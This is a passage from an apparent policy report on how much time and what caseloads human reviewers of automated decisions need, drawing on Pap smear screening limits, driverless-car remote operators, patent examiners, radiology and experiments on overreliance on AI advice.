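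Staffing was low at weekends and varied widely from day to day. It also tended to rise around the annual inspection, so forms that covered only those weeks would have overstated the usual level. An average can also obscure low weekend staffing. A home with 100 hours of nursing on each weekday and 60 on each weekend day averages almost 89 hours a day.

Payroll data show that a nursing home paid a nurse for eight hours, but not how much of that time the nurse spent with residents. In Texas, where the caseloads left out overtime shifts, comparing caseworkers' paid hours with a normal working week would have shown that they were doing a great deal of work that the caseloads didn't count.

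A federal rule of May 2024 would have required nursing homes to have a registered nurse on site at all hours and to provide a minimum number of nursing hours per resident per day. A budget law of July 2025 then blocked enforcement until 2034, as PALTmed (2025), an association for long-term care medicine, explains. CMS formally withdrew the requirements in December 2025 (*Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*, 2025), and the earlier, less specific ones are back in force. Regulators can therefore tell quite precisely how many hours a nursing home's staff worked on a given day, but they have no national minimum to compare that figure with.

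### What an inspector would need

To verify a firm's ratio of cases to reviewers, an inspector would need five kinds of evidence:

- payroll records, including contractors' invoices, to establish who worked and for how many hours
- rosters, to establish who was on reviewing duty and who was in training, on leave, supervising or doing other work
- case assignments, with the firm's definition of a case, to establish how many each person received on each day
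- software logs, to establish which account opened and approved each case, and when
- confidential interviews with reviewers, to find out what the other four leave out.

Each source can correct another. The hypothetical insurer lists twelve reviewers, all real employees, working six hours a day each, which would give them 28.8 seconds per case. Suppose the payroll shows that two of the twelve are on long-term leave, and the roster shows that two others are trainees who may not yet approve anything and that one is a supervisor who reviews only half the time. That leaves the equivalent of 7.5 reviewers, or 18 seconds per case. If the reviewers then say in interviews that they spend two of their six hours answering customers' calls, the time falls to 12 seconds per case, less than half of what the insurer reported.

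The logs would help test what the reviewers say. If reviewers answer calls for two hours a day, approvals should stop or slow down during those hours. If approvals continue at the same rate, the reviewers may be exaggerating, or they may be clicking through cases while they talk. The logs can also reveal approvals made from an account while its owner is on leave. They are weaker evidence of how carefully anyone read a case, since people can falsify the time they appear to spend on it.

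The inspector should choose whom to interview and which days to check, as the Texas monitors chose their caseworkers, because a firm that makes the selection can offer its least busy team. A fairly small random sample can reveal a common problem. If 5% of a firm's daily records for individual reviewers are false, the chance that a sample of *n* records contains none of them is about 0.95ⁿ, which is 21% for 30 records and less than 5% for 60. Finding rare falsification requires a much larger sample, and the calculation assumes that the inspector would recognise a false record.

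Confidentiality matters because reviewers depend on the firm for their jobs. In Texas, caseworkers who refused an overtime shift risked dismissal, and many who described the burden to the monitors still worked for the department. Reviewers at a private company may have more to lose by telling an inspector that they don't read the files, especially if their names are on the approvals.

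## Limits on people who check a machine's work: Pap smears and driverless cars

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, which a laboratory worker called a screener examines under a microscope for cancer or for changes that can lead to it. Most slides are normal, so a screener who hurries will still be right about most of them. American rules have capped the number of slides per screener since the early 1990s. When machines began choosing which parts of a slide the screener should look at, regulators also had to decide how much these shorter reviews should count toward the cap. Anyone who caps the caseloads of people reviewing automated decisions will have to make the same decision.

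### From "Pap mills" to a federal cap

In November 1987 The Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills", laboratories whose screeners had an incentive to rush. The article described women harmed by missed abnormalities, and it reported workloads of about 200 slides a day or more in some laboratories, as Birdsong (2012) recalled in a presentation to a federal advisory committee.

California already had a limit of 75 slides a day, but it had little effect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*, published in May 1988, the limit restricted only how many slides a laboratory could require a screener to read. Many laboratories paid by the slide, and screeners volunteered to read more. The limit also applied to each job separately. The president of the screeners' state association estimated that about 150 screeners in the Los Angeles area had two jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day.

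State legislators proposed a stricter cap of 80 slides a day and 19,000 a year. The laboratories' association called the numbers arbitrary because they ignored differences in ability. Virginia Cardin, who ran a large laboratory, thought 80 to 100 a day was reasonable. But she worried that a flat limit would hurt slower screeners, because a laboratory would have little reason to hire them if others could reliably read 80.

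The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that witnesses at congressional hearings that year also complained of overworked and unqualified staff. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in 1988, and the resulting regulations set the maximum at 100 slides a day. Birdsong says no robust data supported the standard, although a limit was clearly necessary. The figure came from expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices. The public defenders' panel also relied on expert judgment, but it at least published the hours it used to set its caseloads.

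### One hundred slides in eight hours

Section 493.1274 of the federal health regulations (eCFR, *Analytic Systems*) limits each screener to 100 slides in any 24-hour period, "irrespective of the site or laboratory". That wording closes the gap that let Californians read slides at two jobs. The maximum also "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

A screener must take at least eight hours to examine 100 slides, which is an average of 4.8 minutes each. For anyone who spends less time at the microscope, the limit falls in proportion:

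maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8.

A reviewer may examine at most 50 slides in four hours. The rule therefore caps caseload and sets a minimum average review time, but it does not set a minimum time for each slide.

Each screener must also have a personal limit, which can be lower than 100. A supervisor sets this limit and reassesses it at least every six months, based on a recheck of 10% of the cases the screener called negative and a comparison of the screener's readings of abnormal slides with the supervisor's. Supervisors must confirm every abnormal gynecologic finding, so the main danger is that a screener will call an abnormal slide normal, because that slide may not get a second look.

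A laboratory must recheck at least 10% of its negative gynecologic cases before reporting the results. It selects these cases at random and must include some from patients with a higher risk of cervical cancer. It must also record how many slides each screener examines in each 24-hour period and how many hours this takes, including work at other laboratories.

These rules are better designed than most caseload caps, but laboratories have not always followed them carefully. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum. If so, the personal limits did little to distinguish between screeners. Bredt had also never seen a laboratory discover on its own that someone had read too many slides. Laboratories checked that nobody had read more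 than 100 slides but forgot to adjust that limit for hours worked. When inspectors found a breach, the laboratory had to rescreen every slide the person had read that day.

### Half a slide for a machine-guided look

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and picks out 22 small areas, or fields of view, where abnormal cells are most likely. The screener looks at these fields and, if all are normal, can report the slide as negative without looking at the rest. If anything looks abnormal, the screener must examine the whole slide. The FDA allowed each screener up to 200 slides a day with this system, and in 2008 it allowed up to 170 with a competing one.

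Neither limit made clear how to count a slide that a screener had examined both ways. Laboratories and inspectors used different methods until July 2010, when the FDA set out a single rule:

- selected fields only: 0.5 slide
- the whole slide: 1 slide
- selected fields, then the whole slide: 1.5 slides.

The total may not exceed 100 in an eight-hour day. At 4.8 minutes per slide, the three kinds of review are worth 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 minutes. One of the FDA's examples is a screener who does the following in a day:

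| Type of review | Slides | Each counts as | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional smears, whole slide | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Liquid-based slides, whole slide | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Selected fields only | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Selected fields, then whole slide | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| All slides | 115 | | 95 |

The screener has handled 115 slides, but they count as 95, which is within the limit only if the work took at least 7.6 hours. For seven hours at the microscope, the limit would be 87.5, and the same work would exceed it.

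The time saved depends on the share of slides, *f*, that the screener has to examine in full. If every slide goes through the machine first, the daily maximum is 100 ÷ (0.5 + *f*) slides. That is 200 if no slide needs a full review, 142 if a fifth of them do, and 100 if half do. In the last case, the machine saves no counted time.

Bredt reported the objection that a screener who has already seen the suspicious fields knows something about the slide, so a full review afterwards should arguably bring the total to one slide, not one and a half. The rule also gives screeners near the limit an incentive to be less suspicious, because deciding that a slide needs a closer look triples its count and leaves room for fewer slides. But lowering the count for the closer look would leave screeners less time to do it.

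### Whether the ceiling is too high

The original limit of 200 came from the manufacturer's trial, which had eight screeners. The researchers got the highest average, 230 slides a day, by taking someone who screened for only 4.5 hours a day and scaling their count up to eight hours. The pathologist Elsheikh (2015), a critic of the limit, points out that scaling up ignores fatigue and breaks, and that the trial didn't count time spent on the computer.

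*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) tested what happens when the same people speed up. Three screeners in Indiana read 9,667 slides over eight weeks with the machine's help. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more, and then tried to go about 15% faster. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

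Between the first and last phases, the screeners' average workload rose from 88 to 118 slides a day, and the time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7. The share of cases in which they examined the whole slide fell from 25.2% to 20.1%. The share of abnormalities they missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, but these figures are based on 11 and 21 missed cases, so the increase could be due to chance.

The study's main result is that the share of slides the screeners called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, but the published figures are not quite consistent. The separate counts for the three screeners give 8.6% for the last phase, which is still a significant drop. The combined table lists 300 abnormal findings among 3,107 slides, or 9.7%, and a drop that small could easily be due to chance.

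The interviews afterwards support the finding that accuracy suffered. The screeners said they had stopped looking outside the selected fields and had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. They sometimes couldn't tell whether the yeast they remembered was on the current slide or on one from two slides earlier. Two used a timer to keep pace. The researchers had told the screeners the target was not a quota, but they treated it as one.

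The study counted every slide as one, but under the FDA's later rule, 118.5 slides with a full-review rate of 20.1% would count as about 83 slides. The screeners spent 6.7 hours a day at the microscope in that phase, so their limit would have been almost 84. They would have been just within the law at a pace they said they could not keep up routinely. This is strong evidence against treating compliance as proof of careful review, though it comes from only three people in one laboratory.

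A second study of three screeners, using the competing system, had similar results. *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening* (Elsheikh, 2012) also cites a review of earlier studies, which found that machine guidance improved the detection of high-grade abnormalities at 60 to 103 slides a day but not above that. In 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count, examine the whole slide in at least 15% of cases, and screen for no more than seven hours a day. Elsheikh reports that several professional societies endorsed the recommendations. Their members stood to gain from lighter workloads, but unlike the public defenders' panel, they also had data on errors.

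The federal limit did not change. In 2016 Gutierrez presented a government study that timed 102 screeners. For slides that needed only a full manual review, the median time was close to the 4.8 minutes the rule assumes. A limit based on slower reviews, at the 75th percentile, might have had to be lower.

Gutierrez also proposed giving each screener personal weights. The machine would start with median times and update them based on the screener's performance over the previous two to four weeks, possibly within a fixed range. This would be fairer to fast experts. But if the weights depend only on speed, a screener who starts skimming will soon have a higher limit, and the count will no longer reveal the skimming.

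States can set stricter limits, and California's was 80 slides a day in 2010. New York has also had a limit of 80 gynecologic slides, or up to 96 for a screener with documented accuracy. In *Specialty Requirements by Category*, the New York State Department of Health (2026) proposed in August to raise the limit to 100 and drop the special procedure for exceeding 80. The proposal would also count only time spent examining slides, not breaks, toward the eight hours.

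### Counting AI-assisted screening

Newer systems replace the microscope with a screen. The Genius system photographs the whole slide, and an AI algorithm picks out the most relevant cells and shows them in a gallery. The screener must look at every image in the gallery and can also view the rest of the slide. If the diagnosis is still uncertain, the screener should examine the glass slide under a microscope.

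When the FDA authorised the system in January 2024, it kept the old weights. A digital review with the algorithm counts as half a slide, and a full review of the glass slide adds one, so a screener may complete up to 200 digital reviews in a day of at least eight hours. The manufacturer's instructions, Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), give the example of 180 cases reviewed only digitally and six reviewed both digitally and on glass, which together count as 99 slides. Supervisors must still set a limit for each screener.

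In the manufacturer's trial, screeners and pathologists at four laboratories found 81.5% of high-grade or more serious abnormalities with the AI system and 74.0% with a microscope alone. They also raised more false alarms with the system. At one laboratory, however, they found 87.7% of abnormalities of any grade with the system and 93.2% without it. A single national weight can't reflect such differences.

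The trial also timed 12 screeners, whose median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case. All but one were below the 144 seconds corresponding to half a slide. The FDA found almost no relation between a screener's speed and accuracy. The fastest screener recognised 92.3% of abnormal cases and 93.8% of normal ones. The slowest recognised 98.0% of the abnormal cases but called more than a quarter of the normal ones abnormal.

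These results don't contradict the Indiana study. The trial compared different people working at their own pace, and the fast ones may simply have been more skilled. In the Indiana study, the same people had to work faster. Also, 36% of the trial's slides were abnormal. Abnormal slides are much rarer in routine work, and it may be harder to stay alert for them through 200 cases a day.

*Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers routine work at a Dallas laboratory that adopted the system in August 2024. Daily cases stayed about the same, but the average number of screeners on duty fell from 10.4 to 8.1. Screeners handled 94.7 cases a day on average, up from 74.5, and one went from 61 to 122. The laboratory thus used much of the time it saved to manage with fewer people.

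The share of cases with an abnormal result rose from 4.9% to 6.4%, so there is no sign the screeners were missing more. But more abnormal results can mean more false alarms, and the study did not check the diagnoses against later biopsies. One of its five authors works for Hologic. If all 94.7 cases were digital reviews, they would count as about 47 slides, so the study is weak evidence of how well people work at the legal maximum.

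### How many cars one person can supervise

Regulators of driverless cars have had to decide how many vehicles one remote employee may be responsible for. In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued guidelines that let fully autonomous taxis operate in approved areas without a safety operator on board, provided the company had at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles.

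California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required a communication link to a remote operator but set no ratio of operators to cars, so companies chose their own. In November 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise, which General Motors has since closed, said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that the cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time.

The two ratios are hard to compare because the jobs differ. Someone watching three cars for danger must divide their attention all day. A remote assistant at an American company mostly waits for a car to ask for help, such as when something blocks the road, and the car's software keeps driving. This difference resembles Baum and Laux's distinction between a switch and a gate. Slide screeners and benefits reviewers are gates because every case has to pass through them.

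For assistants who respond to requests, the danger is that several cars will need help at once. Suppose each car needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others. If one assistant has three cars, two or more of them will need help at the same moment about 0.3% of the time. With 20 cars, this happens about 12% of the time. But if ten assistants share 200 cars, a car will be waiting for a free assistant only about 4% of the time, although there are still 20 cars per assistant. A large company can therefore justify more cars per assistant than a small one. The calculation fails when requests are not independent, as when a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights, which may leave many cars needing help at once.

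The ratio of cars to remote assistants also can't show whether the software requests help when it should. If the software makes a mistake but rates its confidence as high, it sends no request, and the assistant doesn't learn of the problem, however few cars they oversee.

### How much credit, and who decides it

A natural way to set the credit for machine help is to divide the time a careful review takes with the machine by the time it takes without. The result is valid only if reviewers catch at least as many errors at the faster pace. In the hypothetical benefits office, a routine case takes six minutes. If a software summary halves that time, the daily cap rises from 55 cases to 110. But if reviewers also have to read the whole file in a fifth of cases, each case counts as 0.7 of a case on average, and the cap is 78.

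The company selling the software will want a generous credit, because saving labour is a large part of what it sells. In American slide screening, the manufacturer has a lot of influence over the limit. It runs the trial used to set the limit, and once the FDA approves the limit, it goes into the instructions that laboratories must follow under the regulations. Supervisors can set lower limits for individuals, but Bredt estimated that few did. The office buying the software would also benefit from a generous credit, so neither it nor the seller should have the final say.

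A regulator could instead require an independent test in which the same reviewers handle comparable cases with and without the software. They would work at the pace the cap would allow for a full working day, and some cases would be seeded with known errors. The regulator should repeat the test after major software updates, which may make the credit wrong.

The credit should also depend on what the machine does for the reviewer. The slide systems choose where to look and leave the screener to judge the cells. According to Elsheikh, most of the abnormalities that screeners missed were visible in at least one of the selected fields, so a more careful look could have caught them. Benefits software that recommends refusal has already made the judgment, and its summary may leave out the document that proves it wrong. A reviewer who reads only that summary can't find the error, however long they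 spend, so in such a case the review should earn no credit.

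## Whether more time per case produces more scrutiny

Caseload caps and minimum review times are based on the assumption that reviewers with more time will examine cases more carefully. That could mean that too little time makes review worse, that extra time makes it better, or that forcing reviewers to wait before approving a case makes it better. Each claim needs its own evidence. Someone can accept that nobody checks a benefits file properly in 17 seconds and still doubt that a reviewer given ten minutes would use them. Both measures help only if reviewers spend the added time thinking about the case.

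### Patent examiners who lose hours on promotion

Some of the best evidence about lack of time comes from the US Patent Office, which allots examiners a set number of hours per application and cuts the allotment by 10% to 15% with each rise in pay grade. For artificial intelligence applications, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. For compound tools, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these cuts to study what examiners do when they have less time.

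A patent examiner who runs short of time has a strong reason to grant the application. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent unless the examiner can explain why it doesn't. To reject one, the examiner therefore has to search earlier patents and publications and write an argument, while a grant needs almost no justification. A reviewer of automated decisions is in much the same position if they have to write a paragraph to override a decision but can approve it with one click.

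Frakes and Wasserman compared the decisions individual examiners made at different grades, using about 1.16 million applications, to account for the possibility that the office simply promotes lenient people. The office also assigns applications within a technical field largely at random, so promoted examiners should not have been getting better inventions. Examiners' grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at grade 14 than it had been at grade 7. The difference was 10.3 points when the researchers separated the effect of grade from that of years of experience. The average grant rate was 68%.

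The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Some owners of US patents had applied for the same invention in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Of these patents, those granted by examiners at grade 14 were 7 percentage points less likely to have succeeded in both places than those granted at grade 7. Examiners also relied less on obviousness, the most time-consuming ground for rejection. Its share of all rejections fell by 5 percentage points, from an average of about 45%.

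Promotion also brings independence, which could explain some of this. At the two highest steps examiners gain the authority to sign their own decisions, and people may take less care when nobody checks their work. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at the lower steps, where formal supervision stayed the same. Within a grade, the rate jumped on promotion and eventually drifted down, as it would if examiners were learning to work with less time per case, but probably not if they had stopped caring. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally relax supervision earlier than the rules say.

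The study measured the hours the office allotted, not the hours examiners worked, and some examiners may have made up the difference in their own time. If so, a real loss of hours would have a larger effect than the study found. The study is strong evidence that reducing time reduces scrutiny in work that involves a lot of searching, but the size of the effect can't be applied to reviews that take minutes.

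### Radiologists at double speed

In an experiment published in 2015, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 others, of similar complexity, twice as fast. They had 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but the test treats the scans as independent even though only five readers interpreted them. In *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, an interview about the experiment, Sokolovskaya (2015) called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to the average workload. Two critics, Muroff and Berlin, accept such small studies as pilots but not as a basis for conclusions about all radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make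 more mistakes?*

That criticism is fair, and it applies equally to the three slide screeners in Indiana who called fewer slides abnormal when they sped up. Still, the small experiments agree with the very large patent study, and they have the advantage that the researchers changed the readers' speed without changing their rank or supervision.

### Hurrying with a machine's advice on the screen

Unlike these radiologists, reviewers of automated decisions see an answer before they give their own. Time pressure could make them rely on it more, for example through anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), people predicted students' performance with an AI's help, and a time limit made it harder for them to move away from an initial anchor. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026)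 cites this result and reports a similar test on medical experts.

Their 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, which laboratories use to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic tests. The experts first worked alone. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same percentages with an AI's prediction on the screen. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The predictions came from a real AI, which made substantial errors on about half of the images.

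Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate and made up for some of the accuracy they had lost to the time limit when working alone. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. The time limit left these reversed estimates further from the truth and made the experts depend more on the AI in general, but it did not make reversals more common. A firm that counted only how often its reviewers followed a wrong recommendation would therefore have missed these effects of the time limit.

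Twenty-eight experts each assessed 20 images, making 560 assisted estimates. About 40 of these (7%) were reversals, divided between hurried and unhurried work, which leaves little data for comparing how severe they were. The finding about dependence is more convincing because it uses far more of the data.

Researchers disagree about how settled the wider question is. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools as "robust". Its own experiment assumes this effect in order to validate a new measure of reliance, comparing programmers given one hour for a task with others given four. Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed, and cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on automation less when time was short. Their description seems fairer. Too little time clearly harms review when people have to find the errors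 themselves. It probably also harms review when a machine advises them, but the effect varies from task to task and can go unnoticed when the machine performs well.

### What people do with extra time

Evidence that too little time does harm doesn't establish that extra time helps. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if every examiner had the same hours as a grade 7 examiner, the office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. In a later proposal, they estimated that doubling examination time would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). They estimated that the extra work would cost $660 million a year, against savings of more than $900 million in the costs of obtaining and litigating patents, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

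These figures assume that adding hours would improve patent examiners' work as much as losing hours at promotion worsened it. That is plausible for them, because there is nearly always more earlier literature to search. But a benefits reviewer who can see only a risk score and a recommendation has no comparable way to use another five minutes.

Records of routine work in radiology offer modest support at best. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, which covers 4,862 colon scans, radiologists spent an average of 30.5 minutes on each scan they called normal, and those who spent longer on these scans also detected more polyps. But a 16% increase in time went with only a 1% increase in detection. At that rate, doubling the time would add about 5%. The radiologists also chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful people who would have found more polyps anyway.

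Other records show no benefit from more time. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, 27 CT scans with discrepancies in their reports took an average of 25.8 minutes to read, compared with 25.0 minutes for the control scans. Yee, in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, describes a study in which scans with diagnostic errors took longer to read than others. Her headline implies that the errors caused the delay, but a more likely explanation is that difficult scans take longer to read and are also easier to misread. The same problem arises when inspecting a firm's logs, because a long dwell time may indicate a thorough reviewer or a hard case.

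People who take longer to consider AI advice sometimes defer to it more. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites an experiment in which people who had more time were more likely to abandon their first answer and accept the AI's. Switching may have been sensible if the AI was usually right, but the result doesn't suggest that time makes people more independent. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide, yet they tended to defer to the AI more often when it was wrong, though the evidence for this greater deference was inconclusive.

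Reviewers can also spend the extra time reading the software's justification for its decision. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which the most heavily persuasive explanations made participants much slower but not meaningfully more accurate. Explanations in general made people rely on the AI more, and much of the increase came from cases in which its prediction was wrong. An insurer could increase the time its reviewers spend on each case by having the software write longer, more persuasive summaries, and the reviews might get worse.

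There is reasonable evidence that extra time helps people who have something to search for, but the evidence is weak for people whose main task is to judge a recommendation. A regulator who lowers a caseload cap should also ask what information reviewers can look up.

### Making people decide before they see the answer

If reviewers tend to use extra time to talk themselves into the machine's answer, it might help to have them form their own view before they see that answer. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people's automatic acceptance of advice. The standard reference is an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), forcing reduced overreliance on AI in that experiment more than ordinary explanations did, but people found the most effective versions frustrating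 or cumbersome.

Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. An employer can't assume that reviewers who approve files all day will score high on it.

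In November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues published *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* in npj Digital Medicine. It reports a trial of forcing with an AI that was breaking down. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were resident doctors and 11 were more experienced. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the trial, its recommendations were right for 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the last. In the last block, the visual display also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further clue to the malfunction.

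Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to listen, commit to a classification and rate their confidence. They then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected 58% of its recommendations there. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants who formed their own view first rejected fewer of them (52%) than those who saw the AI's answer first (65%).

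The two groups' results diverged significantly over the four blocks (p = 0.037). For the last block alone, a simple t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 points worse for the forced group to 2 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence that forcing brought no large benefit here, but much weaker evidence that it did harm.

The people who decided first were capable of doing the task themselves. Their accuracy before seeing the AI's answer stayed roughly the same throughout, but they gave up correct answers after seeing it. Their confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the AI, possibly because they had heard that it was 96% accurate and blamed themselves for the disagreements. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked about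 changes in the system.

Schlicker and colleagues did not vary the time available, so the trial can't show what a longer or shorter review would have done. But everyone could replay each recording as often as they liked, so a shortage of time probably doesn't explain the failures. A real malfunction would probably be subtler than a drop to zero, and a doctor at work would know more about the patient. Still, the trial weakens the idea that a reviewer who has examined a case independently will stand by the result.

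### A compulsory pause

A minimum review time is cruder than forcing people to decide first, because it only keeps the "approve" button inactive. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested a similar delay in *Adjust for Trust*. For each of 30 two-option science questions, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In one version, whenever a participant's trust was above 8, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making their final choice.

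The pause reduced overreliance in these moments of high trust and improved accuracy. A different ten-second delay, before the AI's answer appeared, was meant to help participants who trusted the AI too little. They saw a message that the AI was thinking, and the delay made little difference. Waiting may work better when people have something in front of them to think about.

This is encouraging, but it is far from enough to justify a legal minimum. Each condition had only 30 participants, all laypeople recruited online. They earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right, while a benefits reviewer may never find out. The screen also displayed a request to consider the AI's advice carefully, which may account for some of the effect attributed to the pause.

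A legal minimum would also apply to every case, whereas this pause appeared only when trust was high. In another part of the study, Srinivasan and Thomason showed participants arguments against the AI's answer. These helped more when they appeared only at moments of high trust than when they appeared every time. Pauses might also become less effective if they appear every time, especially for someone who sits through dozens of them a day.

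The potential gain is large enough to justify testing pauses on professionals. Doctors in the study accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, but the experiment with pauses did not include doctors.

The length of the pause probably also matters. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people adjusted their pace to the computer's. Very short waits rushed them into errors, while moderate waits gave them more control. The paper also cites a study of coloured highlights that slowed readers down, which worked best in moderation because people skimmed when there were too few and found the text a burden when there were too many. Results from a ten-second wait on a science question don't show how long the wait should be for an insurance file. For now, the evidence for a compulsory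 wait is the weakest of the three, and a regulator that wants one should test it on working reviewers before setting its length in law.

### When the machine is the better judge

Longer reviews may even add errors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports critics' argument that if an AI consistently outperforms people at a task, a human reviewer contributes "noise rather than signal". Doctors often dismiss correct recommendations in favour of their own first impressions, and more time gives them more opportunity to do so.

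Whether review helps depends on how many errors it removes and how many it introduces. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturn a share *d* of its correct decisions. Then

change in accuracy = *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *d*.

If the machine is right 95% of the time, the imaginary benefits office's 3,000 daily recommendations include 150 errors. Reviewers who correct 60% of these fix 90 cases. If they also overturn 4% of the 2,850 correct recommendations, they introduce 114 new errors, and the office makes more mistakes than it would without review. At 2% they would introduce 57, and review would reduce the total. Reviewers have to be more selective as the machine becomes more accurate. Extra time is useful only if it raises *c* enough to make up for any rise in *d*.

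In the first block of the heart-sound trial, for example, the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants who had its help were right only 81% of the time. They must have rejected about 10% of its correct recommendations if they corrected none of its errors, and about 21% if they corrected all of them.

But the same trial shows why an organisation might want reviewers anyway. In the later blocks the participants were more accurate than the AI, because they caught some of its errors. Validation measures a system's accuracy when it is working properly, and reviewers are there partly to catch errors when it malfunctions. They did this poorly in the trial, still accepting 42% of the recommendations in the block where every one was wrong. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor statistics across many patients, may be better placed to notice a malfunction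 than a doctor with one patient and little time.

The formula also counts all errors equally. Wrongly refusing someone's rent money is usually worse than wrongly paying a small sum, so an office might reasonably accept a few more mistakes overall to get fewer wrongful refusals. It could also have its reviewers examine only refusals, so that they couldn't overturn a correct approval.

A more fundamental reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. In an interview with Michigan Law, Nicholson Price, a law professor there, treats double-checking results as only one of the jobs a human in the loop might have. The GDPR's right to contest certain automated decisions is worth little unless someone can consider the objection. Someone should also be able to explain the decision and answer for it. In the four-second signature case, Judge McNulty likewise considered the complaint's accuracy irrelevant.

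This reply is convincing, but it doesn't justify a minimum time for every case. A reviewer who spends ten minutes approving a file that nobody disputes has given the person affected no chance to contest anything. Accountability doesn't necessarily require a review of each decision either, because a manager can answer for a system that they test and monitor properly.

Price's proposal for medicine goes in that direction. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants regulators to test how AI systems perform with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once the systems are in use. That would relieve overextended doctors and could bring care to places with too few of them, but it would also mean giving up the claim that a person reviews each decision.

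Extra time probably helps most in disputed cases, because the claimant can supply facts that the machine never had, giving the reviewer something specific to check. A machine that outperforms people on the same file loses that advantage when the file is incomplete. With its 14 reviewer hours a day, the benefits office could spend half an hour on each of 28 disputed refusals. It would then have to treat the other 2,972 decisions as automated.

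## Production quotas: the disputes over content moderation

A reviewer can use extra time only if the employer allows it. Many employers set a production quota, a minimum number of cases per hour or day, and discipline or underpay staff who fall short. A quota can cancel much of the benefit of a caseload cap.

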